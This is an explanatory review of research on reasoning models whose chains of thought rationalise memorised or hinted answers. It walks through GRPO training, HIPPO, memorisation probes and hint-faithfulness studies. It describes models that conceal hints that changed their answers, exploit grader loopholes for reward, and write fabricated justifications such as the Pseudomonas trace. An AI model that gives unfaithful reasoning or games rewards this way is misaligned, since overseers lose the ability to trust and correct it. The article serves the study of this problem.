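# Training language models with hints so that they reason toward answers instead of rationalising memorised ones

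## Why can a model be rewarded for reasoning it did not do?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model has already memorised the answer because the question appeared in earlier training data, it can give that answer with working that does not lead to it and still receive the full reward. Several recent training methods try to correct this with hints, which are extra information the trainer places in the prompt.

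*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) gives a medical example of the failure. The question describes a four-year-old girl who has coughing fits that last for minutes and end in vomiting, after two weeks of mild fever and a runny nose. The laboratory finds a gram-negative bacterium, which causes disease through a toxin that disables an inhibitory signalling molecule. The task is to choose which of five culture media would grow the bacterium. The illness is whooping cough, the bacterium is *Bordetella pertussis*, and the right medium is Regan-Lowe, option D.

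The model correctly picked D, but in its trace it named the wrong bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, as the cause. It then falsely claimed that *Pseudomonas* has the toxin mechanism of whooping cough and that laboratories isolate it on Regan-Lowe medium. Both claims make the wrong diagnosis fit the right option. A program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key gives this response full marks.

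Before the reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues trained the model on about 5,000 medical questions with only the final answers as targets, plus worked reasoning for a 20% subset. They did this to make it memorise answers. They interpret the *Pseudomonas* trace as a memorised answer with a rationalisation added. That fits the text well, but it is hard to be sure because the question comes from a validation set, which developers normally keep out of training. The model may have seen the question in still earlier data, linked the toxin directly with the medium, or guessed.

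### From a checked answer to a training signal

A rollout is one complete response, including the trace and the answer, that the model generates during training. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes an automatic check. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalises this as a rule that assigns the whole reward to the last token (a word or piece of a word) and zero to every token before it.

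There are good reasons to reward only the final answer. Nobody has to grade the steps, anyone can audit the rule, and a wrong number fails the string comparison however fluent the reasoning is. Pan and colleagues rate the risk of a model gaming such a reward as low. That seems right for the answer, but much less so for the reasoning that leads to it. Trainers often add a format reward, as Lin and colleagues do, but it only checks that the trace and the answer are inside the correct tags.

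GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the reinforcement learning method behind most of the work on this problem. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts (Lin and colleagues use eight), and rollout i receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a rollout if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither of these depends on whether the reasoning steps make sense.

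For example, a model might produce eight rollouts for one question, four with the right answer, which earn 1, and four with a wrong answer, which earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one −1. The model may have derived the answer in two of the correct rollouts, but recalled it in the other two and written plausible reasoning around it. All four still get +1 because the formula uses only each rollout's reward, so training cannot distinguish derivation from recall.

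On balance, the update can even move the model toward recall on questions whose answers it cannot yet derive reliably. Suppose the four failures were all attempts at derivation. Derivation then worked twice in six tries, for an average advantage of (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.33, while recall worked both times, for an average of +1.

Response length may add to this. In the version of GRPO that Pan and colleagues give, the trainer averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a 100-token response gets five times the weight of a token in a 500-token response with the same advantage. If recalled answers come with shorter working, this weighting favours them. Once the model recalls an answer so reliably that all eight rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and training on that question no longer corrects anything.

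The group of eight is invented, and real rollouts do not come with labels. But Lin and colleagues argue likewise that retrieving an answer earns the maximum reward and is much easier to learn than deducing it. They call the underlying condition pre-RL data overlap, meaning that the model's earlier training data already contained questions used in reinforcement learning.

Memorisation is only one reason a model's answer may not match its reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and text. Training on outcomes alone raised their accuracy on five benchmarks, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning consistent with it did not change, because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common. Some of those answers may have been memorised, while others may have a more innocent cause.

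### What rationalisation is, and what it is not

Rationalisation means writing reasoning to justify an answer fixed beforehand. Even flawless reasoning is rationalisation if the answer came first.

In an honest mistake, the reasoning leads to the answer instead of being made up to fit it. For example, a model misremembers a formula, uses it and gets a wrong result, and the trace shows the bad step that led there. Pan and colleagues call such a trace faithful yet incorrect. They contrast it with a correct yet unfaithful trace, which gives the right answer with a fictitious derivation.

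Correct guesses are harder to separate from rationalisation, since they too combine a right answer with bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) includes a physics question about pairs of magnets. The model mistook two south poles facing each other for a pair that attracts, reasoned from that error, and still chose the right option. If the error did come first, the model reached the right option by luck and was not defending an answer it already had. The response would still receive an outcome reward, because that reward depends only on the final answer.

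Multiple-choice questions make this sort of luck more likely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats a correct answer after flawed reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for the correct option. Adding wrong options reduces lucky guesses, and making the wrong options more tempting reduces the preference. A model that guesses blindly among five options has an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in eight rollouts. If only one of the eight is correct, the GRPO formula gives it an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct rollout in the group of eight above.

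Questions often require plain recall of a fact. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites an exam item whose answer is "appeal to ignorance", the name for the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive a name, so a model that recalls it has skipped no reasoning. The medical question needs recall as well, because a model can reason its way to whooping cough but has to remember the link from there to Regan-Lowe medium. Recall is a problem when the model recalls the answer to the question instead of the facts that would lead to it.

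The boundary between reasoning and rationalising a memorised answer is not always sharp. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain style and another that has seen 10,000. The second model may answer the next question by completing a familiar pattern, without having memorised that particular answer or searched much for a solution. Its trace may or may not be a rationalisation, depending on whether the written steps help produce the answer. Checking whether the steps are correct does not settle this.

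### Sound, causal and candid traces

Methods against rationalisation have at least three aims, which are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "faithful" for more than one of them.

The first aim is sound reasoning, in which the steps are correct and support the conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity. A reader can check it from the text by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof through a proof checker.

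Another aim is for the trace to cause the answer, so that a different trace would have led to a different answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by forcing the model to answer after only the first k tokens of its trace. They compare the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the whole trace, and average the difference over every k. A score near zero means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.

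The last aim is for the model to mention in its trace anything that influenced its answer, such as a remark in the prompt. Researchers usually test this by planting a remark that sways the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

Suppose a prompt asks how many pens £12 will buy if three pens cost £2, and someone has added the note "I think it's 18", which is correct. Suppose also that the model answers 18 only because of the note, then writes that £12 is six lots of £2 and that six threes are 18. This working is sound, but it had no effect on the answer, and the model doesn't mention the note.

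Without the note, the model might write that £12 is six lots of £2, add three to six, and answer 9. This reasoning is wrong, but it caused the answer and conceals nothing. A model that has the note could also write "the note gives 18, so 18", which is candid but contains no reasoning about pens.

In a variation that matters for later methods, the note reads "I think it's 9" and nudges the model into the six-plus-three slip, but the model never mentions the note. The answer depends on the written steps, and removing them might well change it, but they leave out the real reason for the slip. Pan and colleagues describe something similar in experiments on smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The traces often changed the answer but left out what caused the change. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a hint can act through the reasoning without being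 named in it, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may still have affected the answer.

Yu and colleagues also point out that an answer may depend heavily on a trace that is too vague or has too many gaps for anyone else to follow. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they found that outcome-only training lowered the causal importance of the trace on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. On the tasks where the final traces were neither causally important nor sufficient for an outside model to recover the answer, training the model to answer with no trace at all gave about the same accuracy. The model could probably work out these answers internally, without relying much on the written trace, so the 19 tasks should not be counted as 19 cases of memorised answers.

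There is therefore a limit to what any judge of written reasoning can achieve. Pan and colleagues argue that a reward model, meaning a model that scores responses, receives only the generated text and so cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a rationalisation. The pens example supports this in the extreme case, where the derivation and the rationalisation are worded identically. Nwadike and colleagues are more hopeful because they would also test the reasoning by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. Both positions seem correct. A judge that only reads can still catch bad rationalisations, such as the *Pseudomonas* trace.

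Lin and colleagues built their method, HIPPO (Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization), around a judge of this kind, which compares ordinary traces with traces written to fit a given answer. After HIPPO training, the model named *Bordetella pertussis*, explained how its toxin works and went from there to Regan-Lowe medium. Lin and colleagues call this derivation faithful, but the text can only show that it is sounder than the *Pseudomonas* story. It still mistakenly equates pertussis toxin with pertactin, a separate protein of the same bacterium.

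### What a hint is

A hint is information in the prompt beyond the question itself. An answer hint is the correct final answer. An abstract hint points to the idea or knowledge needed without revealing the answer. For the coughing girl, it might be a reminder to consider which infections cause long coughing fits in children. A misleading hint, like the note about 9 pens, points to a wrong answer.

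Trainers can use hints to help a model learn from questions it would otherwise get wrong. If all eight rollouts on a question fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from it. A hint that leads a few rollouts to the right answer restores the training signal. Researchers can also use hints to test whether a model follows them and says that it did.

A trainer can also use a hint to produce bad examples on purpose, as HIPPO does. Its hinted prompt starts the model's response with the correct answer and has the model write the reasoning afterwards. The resulting hinted trace is a rationalisation by construction, and the judge can then compare it with a trace that the model wrote without being shown the answer.

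## How do we know that models recall answers and justify them afterwards?

HIPPO's hinted traces are rationalisations because the trainer supplies the answer in advance. It is much harder to show that a model rationalises when nobody has given it the answer. There is good evidence that models have seen many of their reinforcement learning questions before. The evidence that they retrieve remembered answers is weaker, and the evidence that they choose an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it is weaker still.

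### How training sets inherit old questions

Reinforcement learning on mathematics needs hard questions with answers that a program can check. These are scarce, so developers of training sets keep reusing the same ones. Lin and colleagues trace this reuse through several popular sets. SimpleRL-Zoo consists of the training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Big-Math-RL-Verified, with more than 250,000 questions, draws on both, on the American school competitions AMC and AIME, and on the website Art of Problem Solving. NuminaMath has similar sources, and others have built training sets from it, including OpenR1-Math-220k and Skywork-OR1.

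Lin and colleagues used the DeepScaleR dataset for HIPPO's mathematical training, which contains AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, AMC problems up to 2023, and problems from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH. Many of the competition problems had been on the web for years, often with solutions, before Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models that Lin and colleagues started from.

This ancestry makes overlap with the data used for training before RL likely, but it doesn't prove that a particular model has memorised a particular question. The model may never have been trained on that question, or may have been trained on it once and retained nothing useful.

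### Finishing a half-read question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorisation by giving models only the beginning of a question. One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word, with "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, wrote a different question, about divisors.

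Wu and colleagues repeated this on whole test sets, cutting each question at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
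| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a sample of 500 test questions from MATH. The most convincing comparison is between the two years of AIME, although each has only 30 questions. The competition and style are the same, but the 2025 questions came out after Qwen2.5. An ability to guess how competition questions end would have helped in both years.

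Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of their text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is weaker evidence of memorised answers than it looks, because once the model has reconstructed the missing words, it could solve the full question in the ordinary way.

Wu and colleagues also found coherent reasoning in these responses, and even valid Python code that was never run. They take this as a sign that the training data contained the problems with detailed solutions. If so, the model may remember a sound derivation as well as the answer, which is a milder problem than remembering only the answer and inventing a justification for it.

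### Training on random rewards

If a model has already memorised the answers, training might only help it recall them. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

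Part of the improvement comes from formatting. The official chat template, a set of markers that wraps each prompt, lowers the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model gets without the template.

To remove memory from the picture, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. Each problem combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and tested on another 300. The exact answers often have many decimals, so a model would almost never earn a simple right-or-wrong reward. They used a graded one instead:

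r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model answers 8,586.5, the absolute error lowers its score by 0.25 and the relative error by almost nothing, so the score is about 0.75.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with correct rewards, and its scores passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from memorised test questions.

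They also explain how random rewards could strengthen a memory. In their example, GRPO lets each update change a token's probability by up to 20% of its value, so a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4. Above 0.6, GRPO ignores further pushes upward but still applies pushes downward, and the reverse happens below 0.4, so random pushes roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible. The token therefore never reaches the range where only downward pushes apply, and on average it becomes more likely. The tokens of a memorised answer tend to have high probabilities already, so random rewards would reinforce them.

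*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that memorised questions cannot fully explain why random rewards raise accuracy. The study tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training, on newly generated word problems that it could not have memorised. One copy came from early in mid-training, the stage in which developers switch from mostly web text to selected, higher-quality data. Random rewards raised that copy's accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points, from 13.5%.

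In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions used in training with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23%. They suggest that the model already had abilities it wasn't using reliably, and that the instruction was enough for training to bring them out. They acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more dependable way of producing answers.

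These gains vary widely. The 26.8-point average came mostly from four of the eight runs, and across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. This variation also weakens Wu and colleagues' argument, because a few unsuccessful runs on new arithmetic cannot rule out that random rewards sometimes help there. Improvement under random rewards is therefore poor evidence of recall. The half-question test is much better evidence, because a model must have memorised the text to pass it.

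### Looking for retrieval inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where in the network a remembered answer emerges. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28. They compared the original model with a copy trained on spurious rewards, which are unrelated to good reasoning. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards.

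They copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then produced the right answer. This worked well for layers up to 20 and much less well from layer 21 onward. From this and several other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

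Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by undoing the training in a few layers. When they restored the original weights in the main processing blocks of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% on them, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Accuracy on questions they did not consider leaked hardly changed.

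However, that 78% is odd for a set of questions that the original model supposedly got wrong. Differences in prompting or sampling probably affected the result, and some of the leaked questions may only be ones the model answers inconsistently.

Results on MinervaMath raise a bigger doubt about whether layers 18 to 20 retrieve memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treat this set as contaminated because accuracy on it rose sharply under spurious rewards. Resetting the layers lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%, a larger effect than on MATH-500. But in Wu and colleagues' test, the same Qwen model could complete only one of the 272 MinervaMath questions (0.4%), so there is almost no sign that it memorised their wording. The model might remember the answers without the questions, but the layers might also do something else, such as putting an answer into the expected form.

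Yan and colleagues' most selective test supports some role for memory. They trained a simple classifier to recognise leaked questions from activity in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons whenever it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 LiveMathBench questions. Some of the gains on MATH-500 therefore seem to depend on something absent from new questions, but most of the answers to leaked questions stayed correct.

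### How HIPPO's developers created overlap on purpose

Models trained on meaningless rewards provide only limited evidence about ordinary training, which rewards correct answers. Lin and colleagues studied the ordinary case by giving a model memories they had chosen. They started with questions from DeepScaleR for mathematics and MedQA for medicine, and removed those the model already solved in more than half of its attempts, which left about 5,000 hard questions in each field.

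They then fine-tuned the model on the answers, as in the medical example, but kept worked reasoning for a fifth of the data so that the model would not stop reasoning altogether. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on the same questions.

This is a sensible way to encourage the shortcut, but natural overlap is probably less extreme. On the web, a competition problem often appears with its solution, and both are scattered among trillions of other words rather than concentrated in a short fine-tuning run on 5,000 answers. To isolate the effect of overlap, one could train a second model identically except for fine-tuning it on answers to different questions. Any difference between the two models after reinforcement learning would then come from exposure to those particular answers.

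Lin and colleagues used a strong judge model to compare the reasoning before and after reinforcement learning on the MedQA training questions. Among correct responses, the judge rated the reasoning worse after training. This decline matters, but it doesn't show whether the model chose its answer before reasoning. To test that, they used two probes of the model's internal probabilities.

### Can the answer be read off early?

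The logit lens converts the activity of an intermediate layer directly into predictions about the next word, skipping the remaining layers. It shows which answer is most probable partway through a model's computation. Lin and colleagues applied it at every layer and at every step of the written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the correct answer had a high probability in very shallow layers throughout the reasoning. They conclude that the model had retrieved the answer before doing any real work to derive it.

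We would expect an early answer if the model were rationalising, but the conversion is less reliable for shallow layers, which may not represent words the way the last layer does. The result also seems to conflict with the findings of Yan and colleagues, who place retrieval at layers 18 to 20, well past the middle of the network. The two groups trained their models differently, so both could be right. Even if an answer is available early, the model may still use its written reasoning to confirm or reject it.

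### Comparing description lengths

The other probe relies on an idea from research on causality. If one thing causes another, the shortest description of both usually starts with the cause and then explains how it produces the effect. A description in the opposite order tends to repeat information. Lin and colleagues apply this to the reasoning R and the answer A:

Δ = [K(A) + K(R | A)] − [K(R) + K(A | R)]

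K is the length of the shortest description of a text, and K(R | A) is that length for the reasoning R when the answer A is already known. All the terms also take the question as known. The shortest length is impossible to compute, so Lin and colleagues substitute the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, which is larger for less probable texts. They interpret a positive Δ as meaning that the reasoning leads to the answer, and a negative Δ as meaning that the answer leads to the reasoning.

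They sampled responses from the model at each stage of training, kept those with correct answers and averaged Δ:

| Model | DeepScaleR training questions (overlapping) | MATH-500 (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.84 | 13.72 |
| After fine-tuning on answers | 6.08 | 6.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 4.28 |

Lin and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.93 as a collapse of forward reasoning. They say the model still solves about half of the overlapping questions properly, but starts from the answer and makes up the reasoning for the other half.

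We would need the gap for each question, not just the average of 0.93, to know how many cases run backwards. An average near zero could come from a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative cases, or from cases that are all close to zero. The average would also be 0.93 if nine cases in ten had a gap of +2 and the tenth had −8.7, and then only a tenth of the cases would run backwards.

From the original model to the final one, the gap shrank by 13.91 on the overlapping questions and by 9.44 on the control set, MATH-500. About two thirds of the change is therefore not specific to the simulated overlap. The remaining 4.47 could be, but it may also have other causes, because the model originally found the DeepScaleR questions hard and practised on them during reinforcement learning. Equally hard DeepScaleR questions, held back from both stages of training, would be a better control.

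MATH-500 isn't a clean control. Lin and colleagues call it uncontaminated, but in their appendix they cite Wu and colleagues' figure of 54.6% as evidence that models have memorised MATH. That figure is for the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The general Qwen2.5-7B, which is closer to the model Lin and colleagues used, still completed 21.2% of the questions. MATH-500 can therefore show what happens without the extra, simulated overlap, but not how a model behaves on questions it has never seen.

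A more basic problem with the measure is that Δ would be zero for any model with perfectly consistent probabilities, however it arrived at its answers. The probability of a piece of reasoning together with an answer should be the same in either order, because p(A) · p(R | A) = p(R) · p(A | R). A gap appears only because language models give the same reasoning and answer different probabilities depending on which comes first.

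The way the responses were sampled also biases the measure towards a positive result. The model wrote them with the reasoning first, so they tend to look more probable in that order. If the responses are sampled from the same probabilities that later score them, the average gap over all of them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is never negative. Keeping only the correct responses weakens this guarantee but doesn't remove the bias.

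A shrinking gap may therefore mean only that the model has become more used to answering before it reasons. Fine-tuning on bare answers teaches this habit, and at that stage the gap fell by about half on MATH-500 and by more on DeepScaleR. The further fall on overlapping questions during reinforcement learning agrees with the logit lens results. Together the two probes make Lin and colleagues' account plausible, but they don't measure how often models rationalise.

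### Committing to an answer too early

A model can also settle on an answer too soon without having memorised it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models with 3 and 4 billion parameters several kinds of shortcut. In one, the question's index number was secretly the correct answer, and the model came to copy it during reinforcement learning. In another, the checking program wrongly accepted any multiple of five. Zhang and colleagues counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed the check only when the hint or loophole was present.

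They stopped each trace after every step and measured how strongly the model's predictions had concentrated on a few possible answers. In shortcut traces the model was usually confident from early on, while in honest traces its confidence grew gradually. In randomly chosen pairs of one shortcut and one honest trace from the 3-billion-parameter model, the shortcut trace scored higher on this measure 87% of the time for mathematics with hidden answers, where chance would give 50%. For code with an openly stated hint, the figure was only 64%.

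Zhang and colleagues know which traces depended on the shortcut, so their results are better evidence for the link between early confidence and rationalisation than the logit lens alone. Early confidence still doesn't prove rationalisation, because a model that recognises whooping cough from the first line of a case may have good reason to be confident about Regan-Lowe medium straight away.

### Guessing and then checking

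On hard science questions, a model may find the answer by trial and error without deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking. It includes guessing a formula from memory, extending a pattern from a few cases, and searching through numbers until one fits. It appeared in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% of solutions to olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. It accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that earned credit, depending on the model.

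Such a solution is often honest. The model may describe its search openly, and the search does produce the answer. But the solution lacks the derivation that the question was meant to test.

What counts as hacking is also debatable. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues object that it only checked a candidate. But every whole number has just one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is right, and many mathematicians would accept this as a valid solution.

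The automatic detector behind these percentages makes mistakes in both directions. Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, and they describe their rates as lower bounds because the detector found only 61% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked. But about a third of the detector's flags must have been on solutions that the experts accepted, since it flagged 32.4% of all solutions and the experts marked 35.2% as hacked. The rise with difficulty is so steep that it is probably real, but the exact rates could be too high or too low.

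Ren and colleagues also instructed a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and that the detector did not flag as hacking also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so nearly half of the lost accuracy came from solutions the detector had classified as legitimate.

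## What happens to a model's reasoning when it is given the answer?

When researchers supply the answer, they have much less doubt about where the model got it. In the usual hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, records its answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the model's reasoning trace and decides whether it mentions the hint.

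For example, a model might first choose Regan-Lowe medium for the coughing girl, then switch to Thayer-Martin agar when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours it. The test measures only whether the trace discloses the professor's influence. It passes if the model openly defers to the professor, but fails if the model leaves the professor out and argues instead that the girl is infected with *Neisseria*, which does grow on Thayer-Martin agar.

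### From two models to thirty

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) made this test well known with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Young (2026) reports their main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

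Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and always hinting at a wrong option. Text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included them. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, classified the trace as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

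The kind of hint mattered nearly as much as the model. Traces acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of cases when it was a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and in 53.9% when it was attributed to a professor. The rate was 69.9% for an answer key in the question's metadata, 77.7% for a remark about the automatic grader's expected answer, and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission.

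These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young's other method searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 97.3% for the professor hints. Much of the gap is probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The ranking of the models also changes between the two methods, with Qwen3.5-27B moving from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, although Young describes it as stable. The results show that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer, but we shouldn't put much weight on the exact rates.

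A 2026 replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, covers 30 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written in its documentation for some Claude models that they hardly used such hints any more. Redwood also tested correct hints, counting only questions the model had first got wrong. Models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones but acknowledged them less often, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

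Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of judging whether an answer depended on a hint when the hint is right. In one case the metadata gave DeepSeek-R1 the right answer to a question about a contract of sale. The model explained that an earlier oral agreement generally cannot contradict a complete written contract, reached the right option, and added that the metadata confirmed it. It had also written that it should align with the metadata. Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the hint, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did not.

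When Redwood counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the answer depended on it, the gap fell to 21 points. When it instead dropped the questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap fell to 19. It made these corrections separately, so the gap might be smaller with both. Each model had only a few dozen usable questions for right hints, but the gap was in the same direction for all 30 models. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

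Redwood could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints much less often than they had reported, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated its traces as far more candid. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the candour rate came close to the original 39%, so that figure may partly reflect an older judge.

### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Multiple-choice options are a kind of hint, so *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) uses free-response problems. The prompts either attribute the hinted answer to a professor or present it as restricted data that someone forgot to delete. In some versions, the professor gives an arithmetic expression instead of a number. The table shows results on 100 AIME problems for two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

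| Hint | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: mentions hint | Gemini: correct | Gemini: mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | – | 68.5% | – |
| Professor, right number | 47.9% | 4.2% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Leak, right number | 70.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Professor, right expression (two operations) | 25.5% | 14.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Professor, wrong number | 18.9% | 2.2% | 62.9% | 25.7% |
| Leak, wrong number | 10.0% | 1.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |

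Leaking the right answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 53 points, but the leak appeared in only 3% of its traces. So in about half of the responses, the leak turned a wrong answer into a right one without appearing in the trace. The mention rate alone doesn't show this, because Marioriyad and colleagues calculate it over all responses, including those where the model could have solved the problem unaided. Gemini already solved 92% of the MATH-500 problems without a hint, so the lack of mentions there is much less suspicious.

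Gemini mentioned hints written as expressions far more often than hints written as plain numbers. A model can copy a number without comment, but it has to evaluate an expression, and it will usually do that in the trace. GPT-4o gained only 8 points from the expressions, compared with 30 from the professor's plain number. It could surely have carried out two operations, so it seems to have copied given answers much more readily than it used hints it had to work out.

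Wrong hints lowered reported accuracy most on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult school word problems. Gemini's accuracy there fell from 68% to 45% with a wrong number attributed to a professor, and to about 30% with wrong expressions. On AIME, the professor's wrong number reduced Gemini's correct, properly formatted answers from 50 to 22 out of 100 problems. Reported accuracy fell less because it covers only responses in the required format, and those dropped from 73 to 35. Some of the missing responses may have run past the length limit, so the model didn't necessarily adopt the wrong number in all of these cases.

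### Can a hint work through a trace that never mentions it?

These rates don't measure whether the written steps mattered. In a LessWrong post, Dhoot tested the open model OLMo-3 at four stages of training by placing a wrong answer key in the metadata. After the stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, it changed constants or dropped minus signs in some traces, without saying so, until the working gave the hinted option. Claude classified the transcripts and put the rate of this pattern at 42%.

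This may well be rationalisation, but the changed sign could also have led the model to the answer, just as the note about 9 pens led to the mistake of adding six and three.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly classes incomplete accounts as false. They use causal mediation analysis to separate the hint's effect into the part that passes through the trace and the part that does not.

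Let x be the question and x_h the same question with a hint. The model writes the trace c for x and the trace c_h for x_h. Researchers can then combine either prompt with either trace and measure p, the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The hint's direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the trace the model wrote without it. Its indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but inserting the trace the model wrote with it.

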